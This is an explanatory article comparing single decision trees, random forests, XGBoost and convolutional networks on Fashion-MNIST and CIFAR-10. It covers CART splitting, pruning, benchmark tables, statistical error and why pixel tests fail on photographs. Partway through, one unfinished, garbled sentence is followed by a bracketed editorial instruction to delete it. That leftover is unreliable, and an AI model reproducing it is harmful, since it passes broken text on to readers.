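# What interpretability costs in accuracy: single decision trees versus deep networks and ensembles on image benchmarks

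## What is a single decision tree, and why is it called interpretable?

A decision tree is a classifier that sends an input through a sequence of yes/no tests, from the root to a leaf, which gives the label. Every input takes exactly one path, and the tree is called interpretable because a person with the tree on paper can trace that path. Statisticians and computer scientists have built such trees since at least the 1980s, and hospitals and banks still favour them because they can be traced this way. On the standard image benchmarks, a single tree scores well below ensembles, which pool the predictions of many models, and deep networks, which pass an image through many layers of computation. But nobody can trace the arithmetic of those models by hand. The value of a readable model depends on how much accuracy it gives up and what people gain from being able to read it.

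A complete decision tree can be tiny. *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the Python library scikit-learn, shows one that classifies irises into three species. If the petal is at most 0.80 cm wide, the flower belongs to the first species. If it is wider, a second threshold at 1.75 cm separates the second species from the third.

### How CART grows a tree

The standard way to grow a tree from data is CART, short for *Classification and Regression Trees*, the title of a 1984 book by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone. CART uses axis-aligned splits, which are tests that compare one input feature with a threshold. For a grey image of 28×28 pixels, the features are the 784 brightness values. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, write such a test as $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} \le \theta$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list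 of features, $\theta$ is the threshold, and $\mathbf{w}$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If $\mathbf{w}$ can have many non-zero weights, the test is an oblique split.

To choose a split, CART needs a measure of how mixed the classes are at a node. Let $p_k$ be the share of training images at the node that belong to class $k$. The two usual measures of impurity are

$$H_{\text{Gini}} = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k), \qquad H_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

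Gini impurity is the chance that two images drawn at random from the node (putting the first one back) have different labels. Both measures are zero when only one class remains. A candidate split divides the node's $n$ images into $n_{\text{left}}$ and $n_{\text{right}}$, and its score is the weighted impurity of the two halves:

$$G = \frac{n_{\text{left}}}{n} H_{\text{left}} + \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n} H_{\text{right}} .$$

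CART computes $G$ for every feature and every threshold and keeps the split with the lowest $G$. With 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey, the root has up to about 200,000 candidate splits.

Here is one such search with invented numbers. Take five pictures of trousers and five of dresses, bright garments on a black background, and look at one pixel low in the middle of the frame, where trousers have a gap between the legs and a dress has cloth. Suppose the trousers have values 0, 0, 10, 30 and 40 at that pixel, and the dresses 25, 140, 170, 200 and 230. Before any split the Gini impurity is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Four of the possible thresholds give these results:

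| Threshold | At or below it | Above it | Weighted Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 | 3 trousers | 2 trousers, 5 dresses | 0.286 |
| 35 | 4 trousers, 1 dress | 1 trousers, 4 dresses | 0.320 |
| 90 | 5 trousers, 1 dress | 4 dresses | 0.167 |
| 155 | 5 trousers, 2 dresses | 3 dresses | 0.286 |

CART chooses the threshold of 90 because it gives the lowest weighted impurity. The left side has impurity $2 \times \tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 0.278$ and holds 0.6 of the images, while the right side has impurity 0, so the weighted total is $0.6 \times 0.278 = 0.167$. Using entropy leads to the same threshold, with the base-2 entropy falling from 1 to 0.39. A pixel that left three trousers and two dresses on one side, and two trousers and three dresses on the other, would give a weighted impurity of 0.48, barely below the 0.5 with no split, so CART would not choose it.

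The right side now holds only dresses and becomes a leaf. On the left, CART repeats the search on the six images there and might find a pixel beside the hem that the one dress covers and the trousers do not. It keeps splitting until every node is pure or the tree reaches a limit on its depth or on the number of images per node. CART is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each step and never revisits earlier ones, even though a worse first split might have led to a better tree. Finding the best tree is NP-complete under several definitions of "best", which in practice rules out an exact search on large data.

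A tree that grows until its leaves are pure will also fit accidents of the training set, and a split made for the sake of one stray dress looks very much like an accident. Pruning removes such splits. CART's version scores a tree $T$ by

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha \, |\text{leaves of } T| ,$$

where $R(T)$ is the share of training images that the tree gets wrong and $\alpha$ is a price per leaf. In the example, the hem split lowers the error from 0.1 to 0 and adds one leaf, so it pays for itself only while $\alpha$ is below 0.1. The first split lowered the error from 0.5 to 0.1 and survives until $\alpha$ reaches 0.4. (The implementation in scikit-learn measures $R$ by impurity instead of errors, but the logic is the same.)

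### Forests, boosting and convolutional networks

A small change in the training data can also produce a completely different tree, and pruning does not fix this weakness. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) makes use of this instability by growing many trees, often a hundred or more, and having them vote. Each tree is trained on its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement so that about a third of the examples are left out. At each node, the algorithm can choose only from a small random group of features. The trees grow to full size without pruning. Breiman proved that the forest's error is at most $\bar\rho(1-s^2)/s^2$, where $s$ measures how far the trees' votes for the right class exceed those for its closest rival on average, and $\bar\rho$ measures how strongly the trees' successes and failures coincide. The bound is loose, but it shows that randomness can help by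 making the trees' errors coincide less. At $s = 0.5$, cutting $\bar\rho$ from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the bound from 0.6 to 0.15, even if no single tree improves.

Gradient boosting also combines trees, but it grows them one after another, and each new tree corrects the sum of the earlier ones. Friedman's 1999 draft of the paper introducing the method treats this as steepest descent, where each added tree is a step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the trees so far give a picture of a dress a probability of 0.6 for "dress", the next tree for that class is fitted to the remaining 0.4. XGBoost is a well-known implementation. The published version of Friedman's paper, *Greedy function approximation* (2001), calls the resulting models "interpretable", but it also provides special tools for interpreting them, which a single tree doesn't need.

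A deep network is a neural network with many layers, each of which computes features from the previous layer's output. The classic kind for images is the convolutional network. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes its basic unit, which takes a patch of 3×3 pixels as input and has nine weights and one threshold. The same ten numbers apply at every position in the image, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner can detect it in the others too. The filter's outputs form a "feature map". On a 28×28 image, ten learned numbers produce 676 outputs, while a layer connecting every pixel to every output would need about 530,000 weights. Pooling layers then keep, for example, only the largest value in each small block of the map, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the object. Later layers repeat these steps on the maps from earlier ones. The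 layers before the last, together called the backbone, turn the image into features, which the last layer uses to compute a score for each class.

### What "interpretable" means for a tree

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that interpretability depends on the domain and cannot have one all-purpose definition. For a classification tree, a useful definition is that a person can follow an input's path, predict the output, and name the condition that would change it. In the clothing tree above, an image with the value 140 at the middle pixel goes right and is labelled "dress". If the value were 90 or less, the image would go to the hem test, and it would be labelled "trousers" only if the hem pixel were also dark.

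The first two parts of this definition are close to what *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls simulatability, meaning that a person can take the input and the model and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. The third part falls under what Upadhya and Cohen call local interpretability, which includes the effect of small changes to the input. Researchers can test people on each of these parts. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that did this for mathematical formulas, with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and further questions about how it behaves when one variable moves within an interval.

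Not every decision tree is interpretable, however. Lipton pointed out that the size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of a path through it. A full tree of depth ten has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, but classifying an image uses only ten of the tests. A person may therefore be able to check a single prediction even when the whole tree is too large to understand, and Lipton thought a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) still lists decision trees as simulatable models and uses tree size as a proxy for interpretability. How large a tree people can read has to be determined by experiment.

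Images bring a second difficulty, and to my mind a worse one for the reader of a tree, is not a phrase

[Correction: delete the unfinished paragraph just above, which begins "Images bring a second difficulty"; the section continues here.]

Decision trees are also harder to interpret on images, because a test on a single pixel has little intuitive meaning. Lipton's second kind of transparency, decomposability, requires each part of a model to have such meaning, as the test "diastolic blood pressure over 150" does. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave trees "an A+" for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. His supporting story depends on a split having intuitive meaning. He had shown a group of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal cases, with one split on District N, where cases took longer.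 As he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in District N were dragging their feet. Nobody has such knowledge about the pixel in row 22, column 14, so a person can follow a test on it without learning why the picture shows a dress.

The alternative to a readable model is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for a trained model's prediction. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that most affect a network's score. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a husky, one computed for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which region matters but not what the network computes from it. Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, it could replace that model. An explanation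 can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons. An explanation based on race, for instance, may agree closely with a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, because the three are correlated.

Rudin concludes that if a tenth of a model's explanations are wrong, one can trust neither the explanations nor the model. That seems right for a judge deciding one defendant's case, but too strict for an engineer looking for a recurring fault. Lipton is more lenient, and notes that people explain their own decisions after the fact without access to the workings of their brains. A tree's explanation is different in kind because the path through the tree is the computation itself, so it always matches what the tree did, even if the pixels on the path mean little to the reader.

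### The two benchmarks

Fashion-MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of products from the online shop Zalando. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) made them from the shop's front-view thumbnails. They trimmed the margins, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels, sharpened the result, centred it on a 28×28 canvas, inverted the brightness and removed the colour. They left out white products, which hardly stand out from the pale background. The labels come from Zalando's "silhouette code", which in-house fashion experts assign by hand and a separate team reviews. The ten classes are T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot, each with 6,000 training and 1,000 test images.

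Fashion-MNIST copies the format of MNIST, an older collection of handwritten digits, so that researchers could swap one for the other. Xiao (2017) complained in the online announcement that MNIST was overused and too easy, and linked to a demonstration that a single pixel separates most pairs of digits pretty well. MNIST would therefore have made a decision tree that tests one pixel at a time look better than it is.

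CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten equally large classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image has 3,072 features. The pictures come from a much larger web collection, Tiny Images, which its makers have since retracted because of sensitive content (UC Irvine ML Repository, *CIFAR-10*). Paid students removed the wrong results from web searches for each class, but kept photographs in which the object was partly hidden or seen from an odd angle, as long as a person could still identify it. A frog in CIFAR-10 can therefore be anywhere in the frame, on any background, whereas a boot in Fashion-MNIST is always centred on a black background. Both test sets have 10,000 images, so one percentage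 point of accuracy equals 100 images, and random guessing gets about 1,000 right.

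## How large is the accuracy gap on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10?

A single decision tree correctly labels about 80% of the test images in Fashion-MNIST (clothing thumbnails), but only about 30% in CIFAR-10 (small photographs). XGBoost, the best of the ordinary tree ensembles on both datasets, reaches 91% and 55%. Good deep networks reach about 97% and 96%, so the gap between a single tree and a deep network is about 17 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and about 66 on CIFAR-10. These scores come from different papers with different amounts of tuning, and some of the CIFAR-10 networks were trained on extra images, so a fair comparison might show smaller gaps.

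### Fashion-MNIST

Xiao and colleagues published Fashion-MNIST in 2017 along with its first baselines. They ran the standard scikit-learn classifiers under many settings, trained each one five times on reshuffled data, and averaged the test accuracy. Their highest score came from a support vector machine, which separates classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin to the training images. In *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data*, Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues (2024) tested trees with richer splits and tuned an ordinary tree, a random forest and XGBoost for comparison.

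The dataset's repository lists submitted scores for deep networks, which Zalando Research warns it has not tested. Two relevant scores are for ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry the input of each block of layers past the block, and WRN-40-4, a deeper and wider network of the same family with 8.9 million weights. The last row of the table gives the best published score that Bertsimas and colleagues knew of, from a method that searches automatically for a good network design.

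| Model | Test accuracy | Errors per 10,000 images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 79.8% | 2,020 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Single tree | 79.97% | 2,003 | Bertsimas and colleagues |
| Random forest | 84.42% | 1,558 | Bertsimas and colleagues |
| Random forest | 87.3% | 1,270 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Gradient boosting | 88.0% | 1,200 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Support vector machine | 89.7% | 1,030 | Xiao and colleagues |
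| XGBoost | 90.81% | 919 | Bertsimas and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | 94.9% | 510 | Zalando Research, submitted |
| WRN-40-4 | 96.7% | 330 | Zalando Research, submitted |
| Best network cited in 2024 | 96.91% | 309 | Bertsimas and colleagues |

The single tree's accuracy varies little across settings. Xiao and colleagues tested twelve combinations of two impurity measures, two ways of choosing thresholds and three depth limits, and all twelve scored between 77.7% and 79.8%. Picking the best of the twelve by its test score slightly overstates the tree's accuracy, but Bertsimas and colleagues selected their tree without looking at the test set and still got 79.97%. The best setting in Xiao and colleagues' tests had a depth limit of 10, and raising the limit to 50 lowered the score to 78.9%. A tree of depth 10 is still large, and one that fits on a page would presumably score lower.

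Most deep networks also score below the last rows of the table. Bertsimas and colleagues put the usual range at 92–94%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how reliable convolutional networks are, cites a 2019 result of 92.89% for the 16-layer network VGG16, only about two points above XGBoost. Most of the networks that score higher use data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the images as well as the originals. Both WRN-40-4 and the submitted ResNet-18 were trained this way.

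Models other than deep networks can also score above 90%. The repository lists 92.6% for a support vector machine given hand-designed edge features instead of raw pixels. *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine* (2025) reports 94.68% for a classifier built from logical clauses, each a conjunction of yes/no conditions on the image. That result required augmentation and 8,000 clauses per class, more than anyone would read. But a version with 20 clauses per class reached about 93%, using edge maps precomputed with fixed filters.

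### CIFAR-10

Models built from ordinary trees do much worse on the photographs in CIFAR-10. Bertsimas and colleagues measured 30.46% accuracy for a tuned CART tree, about three times what random guessing would score, and the random forest and XGBoost both scored below 56%.

They compare these scores with 99.5% from a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. The transformer was first trained on images outside CIFAR-10 and the tree was not, so a network trained only on CIFAR-10 is a better comparison. Jordan's *CIFAR-10 Airbench*, a code repository for fast training, reports 96.0% for ResNet-18 under the training procedure that most CIFAR-10 studies use.

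*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (October 2026) benchmarks several weaker networks, all trained from scratch on the same data. These include LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and a multilayer network without convolutions.

| Model | Test accuracy | Errors per 10,000 images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 30.46% | 6,954 | Bertsimas and colleagues |
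| Random forest | 43.03% | 5,697 | Bertsimas and colleagues |
| Multilayer network, no convolutions | 52.60% | 4,740 | *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* |
| XGBoost | 55.41% | 4,459 | Bertsimas and colleagues |
| LeNet | 70.87% | 2,913 | *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* |
| ResNet-18 | 83.44% | 1,656 | *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* |
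| ResNet-18, usual training | 96.0% | 400 | Jordan |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained | 99.5% | 50 | Bertsimas and colleagues |

In this table, the network without convolutions scores slightly below XGBoost, so a neural network does not necessarily beat an ensemble of trees on photographs. The two ResNet-18 rows differ by 12.6 points although the architecture is nominally the same, probably because of differences in training length, augmentation and how the network was adapted to 32×32 images. Pre-training alone would not close the gap. In the same benchmark, starting ResNet-18 from weights learned on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy by only 2.4 points, to 85.84%.

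Augmentation also gives the networks an advantage, because the tree was not trained on flipped and shifted copies of the images, though it could have been. *Exploring the Hierarchical Reasoning Model for Small Natural-Image Classification Without Augmentation* (2025) trained a small convolutional network on the plain CIFAR-10 images and got 77.22%. This is perhaps the closest match for a tree trained on the same images, and it is still 47 points above the tree and 22 above XGBoost. The networks' lead over XGBoost is therefore 22 points with plain images, 41 with the usual training and 44 when outside images are added as well. Their lead over a single tree is at least 46 points in all three comparisons.

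Well-trained networks routinely score 96% on CIFAR-10, and some recent work treats that score as a fixed target and competes on training time. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, reached 96% in 46.3 seconds, and a later version in the repository takes about 27. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents shortened a version of this recipe from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds while keeping average accuracy at 96.0%. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that reaching 94% now takes under two seconds. A network this accurate therefore takes little compute to train, so saving compute is not much of a reason to prefer a tree on CIFAR-10.

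### Percentage points or ratio of errors?

XGBoost's accuracy falls between the single tree's and the deep network's, so each gap can be split into two steps, from one tree to an ensemble and from the ensemble to a deep network. The ensemble lacks the tree's single readable path, and the deep network also lacks tests on the original pixels. The table below uses the best cited network for Fashion-MNIST and the ResNet-18 with the usual training for CIFAR-10. The ratio is the weaker model's error rate divided by the stronger model's.

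| Comparison | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: single tree to XGBoost | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST: XGBoost to deep network | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST: single tree to deep network | 16.9 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10: single tree to XGBoost | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10: XGBoost to deep network | 40.6 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10: single tree to deep network | 65.5 | 17.4 |

In percentage points, XGBoost closes almost two thirds of the accuracy gap between the single tree and the deep network on Fashion-MNIST, but well under half of it on CIFAR-10. Measured by the ratio of errors, the deep network brings the larger improvement on both datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, XGBoost makes about half as many errors as the tree, and the deep network makes a third as many as XGBoost.

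If all mistakes are equally serious, as with mislabelled products in a shop's catalogue, the gap in percentage points shows how much is lost by using a tree. On Fashion-MNIST, that is 169 more mistakes in every 1,000 images. The ratio of error rates is more useful for comparing methods that are all close to perfect, where halving the errors may be a real achievement but changes accuracy by less than a point. The ratio can also mislead. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the best tree of Xiao and colleagues got 88.6%, while convolutional networks can reach 99.7% according to Zalando Research. That 11-point gap is the smallest of the three datasets, but the tree makes 38 times as many errors, which is the largest ratio. Points seem the better measure of how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, though the ratio helps show how much of the remaining error is avoidable.

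The ratio also depends heavily on the choice of network. On CIFAR-10, replacing the 96.0%-accurate network with the pre-trained transformer adds 3.5 points to the gap but multiplies the ratio by eight, to 139.

### Could chance or tuning explain the gap?

Chance can't. If a model is right with probability $p$ on a randomly drawn image, its measured accuracy on $n$ images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

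With $p = 0.8$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for a measured accuracy of 80% is roughly 79.2% to 80.8%. At 96% accuracy, the standard error is 0.2 points. Averaging over five training runs, as Xiao and colleagues did, does not reduce this error, because all five runs are evaluated on the same 10,000 test images.

When two models face the same images, only the images that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. Let $b$ be the share that only the better model gets right, $c$ the share that only the worse one gets right, and $d = b - c$ the gap. The standard error of the gap is then

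$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - d^2}{n}} .$$

The papers do not report $b$ and $c$, but their sum cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. For the tree and the forest of Bertsimas and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST, the error rates sum to 0.356 and differ by 0.0445, so the standard error of the gap is at most 0.6 points. This is the smallest gap between a tree and an ensemble in the two tables, and it is still more than seven standard errors.

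Tuning matters more. The two random forests on Fashion-MNIST differ by 2.9 points, which is as much as many papers report for a new method. The table that Xiao and colleagues published suggests a reason. Their forest of 100 trees got 87.3% when the trees could grow to a depth of 100, but only 83.8% with a depth limit of 10. Forests of just ten deep trees got 84.7–85.3%. Bertsimas and colleagues probably searched over forests that were too shallow or too small. Their forest is also a little weak on MNIST, with 94.18% where the larger forests of Xiao and colleagues reach 96% or more. (A depth limit protects a single tree from overfitting, but in a forest the vote already does that job.)

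On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracy gap between a single tree and a forest is therefore closer to 7.5 points than to 4.5. The CIFAR-10 forest's 43.03% may be too low for the same reason, although XGBoost is the stronger ensemble there anyway. Boosting's advantage over a single tree also depends on its settings. In the 2017 baselines, ten rounds of boosting with trees of depth 3 reached only 78.2%, less than the best single tree, while 100 rounds with trees of depth 10 reached 88.0%.

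### Duplicates and wrong labels

A test score can also be too high because some test images are nearly identical to training images, and a model can classify those from memory. Geier (2019), in *Training on Test Data*, looked for such pairs in Fashion-MNIST. Geier used a convolutional network to extract features from every image, ranked pairs of training and test images by how similar their features were, and had a human analyst review the closest pairs in each class. Two images counted as very similar if their shape, outline and tone matched and they differed by at most one detail, such as a button or a zip. After Geier removed the 5.98% of test images that met this standard, a decision tree's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.3% and a random forest's from 84.4% to 84.0%.

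From these figures, one can estimate that the tree classified roughly 88% of the removed images correctly and the forest roughly 91%. The duplicates were therefore easier than average for both, but there were so few that removing them widened the gap between tree and forest by only 0.2 points. Geier did not test a strong deep network, which might be better at memorising. But even if the network with 96.91% accuracy got all 598 removed images right, it would still have 9,093 correct answers on the remaining 9,402 images, or 96.7%.

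The same calculation works for CIFAR-10, where Geier cites an earlier estimate that 3.3% of the images have a counterpart in the other set. A network with 96.0% accuracy must score at least 95.9% on the rest. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) checked the effect of duplicates with four deep networks, including a vision transformer, on simplified tasks such as telling animals from artefacts. Errors rose slightly on a version of the test set with the duplicates replaced. They rose much more on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set built to resemble the original, so 96% may be too optimistic for new photographs. Even so, accuracy would have to fall by 66 percentage points to reach 30%.

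Wrong labels are harder to bound. In *The Fashion MNIST Dataset contains Hundreds of Miscategorized Items*, Tata and Mauck (2023) reported hundreds of wrong labels and other faults from an automated audit. Their company, Cleanlab, sells the auditing software, so it had an interest in finding many. But even several hundred faults among 70,000 images are only about 1%. Wrong labels would also tend to make the measured gap smaller, because a model is marked wrong when it correctly recognises a mislabelled garment, and the more accurate model does this more often.

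Label errors make small differences between good models unreliable. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, a 2021 study of ten datasets, corrected the labels of CIFAR-10 and found that the smaller network VGG-11 overtakes the larger VGG-19 if the share of originally mislabelled examples rises by just 5%. On Fashion-MNIST, the difference between the networks at 96.7% and 96.91% is 21 images, which is too small to be meaningful. The best network's lead over the single tree is 1,694 images, which is large enough to be.

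### What 80% means when people score 83.5%

The Fashion-MNIST repository also lists a human accuracy of 83.5%. Crowd workers without fashion expertise labeled 1,000 randomly chosen test images, and the majority of three labels counted as the answer for each image. Zalando Research has not verified this submission either. With only 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.2 points, so the true figure for such a group could easily be 82% or 85%.

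A single tree is only about 3.5 points worse than untrained people, and a good random forest is better than they are. The images are tiny and grey, four of the ten classes are similar garments (T-shirt/top, shirt, pullover and coat), and the labels were given to the products in the shop's catalogue, not to these shrunken pictures. Some of the tree's 2,000 errors, or one image in five, are therefore probably mistakes that a shopper would make too. Nobody can tell how many from the two percentages alone, since the tree and the crowd may fail on different images.

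The best networks score 13 points higher than the crowd workers, so the small pictures clearly contain enough information to recover most of the labels. The human score is therefore not an upper limit on accuracy, and it doesn't justify the tree's even lower score. The tree and the networks had 60,000 labelled examples from which to learn where Zalando draws the line between a shirt and a pullover. The repository doesn't mention any comparable training for the crowd workers, who may have seen no labelled examples and would probably have done better after studying a few hundred.

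How uncertain people are about these images also shows in a larger set of labels. Ishida and colleagues collected several labels for every Fashion-MNIST test image through a crowdsourcing service. They then merged the ten classes into two groups, with shirts, dresses, coats, pullovers and T-shirts on one side and everything else on the other. Even on this easy question, the minority answer received 3.5% of the labels on average. A ResNet-18 trained on the original labels disagreed with a randomly chosen human label 3.9% of the time, so it was already close to the best that any model could do against such labels. (Whether disagreement among people counts as noise in the data is a separate dispute, which matters for the claim that simple models can always match complex ones.)

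For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected labels from around 50 people for each CIFAR-10 test image. Using these labels, Ishida and colleagues estimated less disagreement than on Fashion-MNIST, again after merging the classes into two groups. The groupings differ between the datasets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people find the CIFAR-10 photographs less ambiguous than the Fashion-MNIST clothes. A single tree, however, misclassifies 70% of the photographs and 20% of the clothes, so ambiguity may account for part of its error on Fashion-MNIST but cannot explain why it fails on CIFAR-10.

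## Why does a tree that tests single pixels fail on photographs?

A decision tree fails on photographs mainly because each of its tests uses a fixed pixel, while the object can be anywhere in the frame, in any colour and under any light. It does even worse because every split divides the training images between branches that are fitted separately, and because thresholds on single pixels are a poor way to compare two pixels. These weaknesses matter much less for centred pictures of clothes.

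### A fixed pixel and a moving object

Suppose a row of eight pixels shows a dark background on the left and a bright object on the right, and a tree first tests whether the fifth pixel's value is at most 110.

| Version of the row | Pixel values | Fifth pixel | Branch | Largest jump between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20, 20, 20, 20, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 200 | Right | 180 |
| Edge moved by one pixel | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 200, 200, 200 | 20 | Left | 180 |
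| Half the light | 10, 10, 10, 10, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | Left | 90 |
| Colours swapped | 200, 200, 200, 200, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | Left | 180 |

All four rows contain one sharp edge, but only the original goes to the right branch. The other three go left, where CART chose the later tests to suit different images. The largest jump, shown in the last column, is a better feature because a threshold of 50 on it would detect the edge in every row. A convolutional network can compute this jump with two small filters, one for each direction of the edge, and a pooling step that keeps the largest output.

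One changed test result may do no harm, but a path contains many tests. If a small shift had a 5% chance of changing each test's result, independently of the others, an image would have only a $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ chance of staying on its path through ten tests. An image that left its path might still reach a leaf with the right label, but only by luck.

Movement also makes it harder for CART to find useful pixels. Suppose one pixel is always dark for centred trousers and always bright for centred dresses. Now let the garments move, so that this pixel falls on the right spot in only a tenth of the pictures and is bright half the time in the rest, for both garments. It is then bright in 55% of the dresses and 45% of the trousers. With equal numbers of each garment, splitting on this pixel lowers the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0 when the garments are centred, but only to 0.495 when they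 move. The reduction is a hundredth as large because it is proportional to the square of the share of pictures in which the pixel falls on the right spot.

CART also makes no use of which pixels are neighbours. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, CART would grow the same tree with the pixels renumbered. In *Manifold Oblique Random Forests*, Perry, Li and colleagues (2019) conjecture that this is part of why convolutional networks beat forests on images. In one of their simulations, each example is a ring of 100 values, all 0 except for two separate runs of 1s. The runs have lengths five and five in one class, and four and six in the other.

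Ten of the 100 values are therefore 1 in both classes. If the runs can start anywhere, each value is 1 with a probability of 10% whatever the class, so testing a single value doesn't help tell the classes apart. Testing a few neighbours doesn't help much either. For any $k$ up to 5, the number of places where $k$ neighbouring values are all 1 is $12 - 2k$ in both classes. Only the second class contains six 1s in a row, and a tree would have to look for them separately at each of 100 positions. Perry and colleagues compared forests of 500 trees, XGBoost and other standard classifiers on this task, and most did no better than guessing. A small convolutional network did well, as did their own forest, which splits on sums over neighbouring values.

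Perry and colleagues note that a model without some tolerance for shifts needs either informative features that stay at the same pixels or training data that cover every position where those features can occur. Fashion-MNIST largely meets the first condition, and CIFAR-10 meets neither.

### Every split divides the data

A balanced tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, so each leaf gets about 59 of the 60,000 training images in Fashion-MNIST, or about 49 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. If the root sends half of the cats left and half right, each subtree has to learn to recognize cats from only half of the examples. A 3×3 convolutional filter has ten parameters, and training on Fashion-MNIST fits them to all 60,000 images at 676 positions each, or about 40 million patches.

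Small nodes also make it hard to tell a useful pixel from one that separates the classes by chance. In a node with $n$ images, half from each of two classes, a useless pixel that divides the images into equal halves still lowers the Gini impurity by about $1/(2n)$ on average. With 59 images, this is 0.008, which is more than the 0.005 that the pixel in the moving-garment example really contributes. On CIFAR-10, CART also picks the best of 3,072 features. If these varied independently (neighbouring pixels don't), a node would need about 1,300 images before the useful pixel typically beat the best of the useless ones. In a balanced tree on CIFAR-10, every node from depth 6 onwards has fewer images than that.

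Bertsimas and colleagues also note that each new split in an ordinary tree must divide the data in a leaf and predict from the parts, which quickly leads to overfitting if there is no meaningful way to divide the data. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) adds that trees grown on slightly different samples perform about equally well when the samples are large, but can differ greatly when they are small. The lower nodes of a deep tree always work with small samples, however large the training set is. This is consistent with the slightly lower scores of very deep single trees on Fashion-MNIST.

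One could try to meet Perry and colleagues' second condition by training the tree on shifted copies of each photograph. Shifts of up to four pixels in each direction, with and without mirroring, would turn each CIFAR-10 image into 162 images and expand the training set to 8.1 million. Since each level of a tree halves the number of images per node, the larger set would allow about seven more levels with the same number of images per leaf. The tree could use those levels to locate the object, but it would then have over 100,000 leaves, and the copies would show only the cats and other objects already in the training set.

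### Slanted boundaries and boxes

The simplest way to detect an edge is to check whether pixel A is brighter than pixel B. If we plot A's brightness against B's, the answer changes along the diagonal. A tree that tests single pixels can only cut parallel to the axes, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a staircase of $m$ equal strips misclassifies $1/(4m)$ of the cases. Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 strips, or 50 leaves, whereas a single oblique split has no error.

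The number of leaves grows quickly as pixels are added. To decide whether one pixel is brighter than the average of two others, with the same 1% error, a regular grid needs $17 \times 17 = 289$ columns and 578 leaves. That is more than half of the 1,024 leaves in a full tree of depth ten, all used to compare three pixels in one place. CART might find an arrangement with somewhat fewer leaves, but real photographs are also harder than this example because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. The data therefore cluster around the diagonal, where the staircase's errors occur.

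Yoshua Bengio, Olivier Delalleau and Clarence Simard made a more general argument in *Decision Trees Do Not Generalize to New Variations* (2010). A tree divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each leaf, and makes a separate prediction in each. It needs at least one training example in a region to make a sensible prediction there. If the correct label changes so often that the tree needs a million regions, it needs at least a million examples. Even if the labels follow a pattern across regions, the tree cannot use that pattern to predict the label in a region where it has no examples.

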